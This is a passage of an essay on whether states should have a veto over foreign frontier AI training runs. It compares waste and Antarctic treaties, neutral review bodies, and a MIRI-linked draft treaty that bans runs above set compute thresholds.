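The researchers' answers support the claim that AI might cause a catastrophe, but they don't show which project is dangerous. The researchers were asked about AI in general, whereas a veto would apply to a single training run, and most runs will not cause a catastrophe even if one of them could.

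Even if all the premises are true, they establish only that consultation followed by compensation is inadequate protection, not that each foreign government should have a veto. If a project threatened everyone, State B's consent would not make it acceptable, because B cannot accept the risk on behalf of State D. A ban, or a decision by a body that acts for everyone at risk, would fit the danger better.

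### Nearly 200 vetoes

Individual vetoes are a problem partly because so many states would hold one. Spain was the only other state with a claim to the water of the Carol, but an uncontrolled model could do harm anywhere, and the 2001 Articles do not require a shared border. The United Nations has 193 members, so A would need 192 consents. If each of the other states had a 1 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the rest, the chance that all would agree would be 0.99¹⁹², or about 15 per cent. Governments influence each other, so this figure is only illustrative.

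Some refusals would have nothing to do with safety. C might block A's run while preparing its own, and a government that did not fear the run could give its consent in exchange for a loan or a trade concession. If A could block C's runs in return, neither would train anything. Someone who thinks every frontier run is too dangerous would welcome that, but it would also deprive countries that had refused nothing, including poor ones that might have gained most from better medicine or teaching.

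Governments would also disagree about which runs needed consent. If C decided how likely a disaster was, the exception would cover any project C disliked, whereas it would probably cover nothing if A decided.

Customary international law does not support a veto. Governments have built reactors, tested bombs and brought dangerous microbes into laboratories without generally asking other states for permission. Supporters of a veto can answer that they are proposing what the law should become, and that the 1957 Lake Lanoux tribunal described only the practice of its time.

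### The Institut's resolution of 2025

Some lawyers have recently tried to strengthen the rules on irreversible harm. In August 2025 the Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars and judges, adopted a resolution in Rabat, *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025). Its definition of risk, which includes "a low probability of disastrous impacts", largely repeats the 2001 wording but adds long-term impacts.

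The procedure is more demanding than the International Court of Justice's version. A state must assess a project if there are "plausible indications" that it may cause harm, and must notify all other states if the assessment finds a risk. It must also take precautions where the harm may be serious or irreversible. Any state may take legal action over a breach, even if it has suffered no special injury. A similar rule for AI would settle whom A has to notify, and would give D the same standing as a powerful neighbour.

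However, the resolution covers only the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, and it protects only natural things such as water, air, animals and plants. It would not cover a model that disabled B's banks. It is also not binding. Most importantly, it requires consultation and not consent, even for irreversible harm. Its drafters were free to propose a bolder rule, so their choice is some evidence that a veto has little support among international lawyers.

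### Why states accepted consent for waste

States have sometimes given one another vetoes by treaty. The best-known example is the Basel Convention of 1989. In the 1980s, companies from rich countries were shipping toxic waste to poorer ones, and in 1988 Nigeria discovered thousands of drums of Italian waste in the port town of Koko. Under the convention, an exporting state may not let a shipment leave until the importing state has agreed in writing, so silence blocks the shipment. Transit states must normally agree too, though they may waive this requirement.

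Exporting countries could accept this because the waste would enter someone else's territory. The veto protected each government's control over its own land, the same principle on which Spain lost. Refusal also did the exporter fairly little harm, since it could treat the waste at home or find another buyer, and no single country could shut down the chemical industry by refusing.

A finished model offered for sale in state B resembles a shipment of hazardous waste under the Basel Convention, and B can already keep it out. A training run in state A sends nothing to B. The convention is therefore a much better precedent for letting B refuse a product than for letting B forbid A to make it. The United States, which hosts much of the world's frontier training, signed the convention but has never ratified it.

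Antarctica is a closer parallel. Under a convention negotiated in 1988, opening an area there to mining would have required consensus among the members of a commission, so each member would have had a veto. Governments could consider this because most of them recognise no country's sovereignty over the continent, and none had a mining industry there to lose. Australia and France then decided that the convention was too permissive. It never entered into force, and in 1991 the governments agreed to ban mining instead. AI laboratories differ greatly because they are on the undisputed territory of powerful states and already earn a great deal of money.

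### Ways to avoid a single state's refusal

Supporters of an exception could propose giving the decision to a neutral body instead of defending 192 separate vetoes. The United States and Canada have had a similar arrangement since 1909. Neither government may allow a dam that raises the water on the other's side of the border unless a joint commission approves it or the two governments make a special agreement. The commission has three members from each country and decides by majority.

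An AI body would need more members. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten rotating members. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and no member would have a veto. C could not stop A's run alone, but A could lose the vote, which gives a leading AI power a reason to stay out.

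*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would audit large projects and could pause them if it judged the risks unacceptable. Leaving this judgement to experts would reduce the influence of diplomatic quarrels, although governments would still appoint and pay the experts.

A pause until independent reviewers have reported is easier to reconcile with existing law than a veto, because courts already order temporary restraint. But whether the pause stays temporary depends on what the reviewers must find. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also report a disagreement among researchers about who should have to prove what. Righetti looks for tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous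 enough to justify a pause, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. A would probably start its training run after a short wait under Righetti's approach, but the pause could last for years under Miotti and Wasil's, because nobody yet knows how to produce the evidence they want.

The third possibility is to require consent only for training runs above an agreed size. This would exempt most projects, but the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare set their thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The right threshold also changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years.

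The most defensible version of the exception combines these ideas. A laboratory would delay a very large run for a fixed period while neutral reviewers examined it, and a qualified majority could extend the delay if they found a specific danger that the laboratory could not control. This arrangement would still need a treaty, and it would not satisfy anyone who thinks the reviewers cannot recognise the danger in time.

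### A ban in place of consultation

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold that view. The nonprofit's leaders argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would therefore prohibit the largest runs outright, for decades if necessary. Article IV of the book's draft treaty sets out rules for such a prohibition, which an International Superintelligence Agency would enforce.

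| Computation used | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report before starting; the agency may refuse, monitor or pause the run |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Two thirds of the council could approve exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars. In the middle band, the report would have to include all the training code, whereas the 2001 Articles could allow a state to withhold it. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could begin. But the agency could extend that period as often as it liked, subject to appeal, so a cautious agency could delay a project almost indefinitely.

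The ban would stop far more than unusually large experimental runs. Today's largest runs exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Existing models could remain in use. To prevent secret training, the agreement would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. It would also restrict research into better training methods, which would otherwise eventually allow a permitted run to reach the level of ability the ban is meant to prevent.

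Nobody can predict the size at which a model becomes dangerous, so Scher and colleagues would have the ban take effect well before models reach it. Once a model's weights exist, someone can steal or misuse them. They think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want both governments to lead the agreement. They also argue that regulators in other industries, such as nuclear power, take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

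A critic can object that nobody has measured that 10 per cent, and that if the true figure is very small, the ban gives up decades of useful technology for little. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would forgo benefits, burden industry, surrender the American lead and risk leaking secrets, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and question researchers. They reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could control a superintelligence, which would be a worse threat to freedom. This is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If it is distant, the monitoring would do certain harm to guard against a speculative threat.

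The book's draft of the plan has a council of 15 members, ten of them elected, while the version by Scher and colleagues would begin with an executive council of only the United States and China. The Scher version is more likely to attract those two governments, whose laboratories matter most. D would benefit from the ban under that version, but would have no more say over a dangerous run than it has now.

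Countries that refused to join would be a problem for either version. A treaty does not bind a state that has not accepted it, so these countries could still rely on the rule from Lac Lanoux. The book's draft notes that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built the bomb. Scher and colleagues would start with sanctions and export controls, but would allow members to go as far as disrupting a dangerous project. Any use of force would need a justification under the UN Charter, and fear of a future model would be a weak one.

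Scher and colleagues say that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They suggest reaching it in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and make AI projects more transparent. A government could take that first step by telling other governments about its next large training run and listening to their replies.
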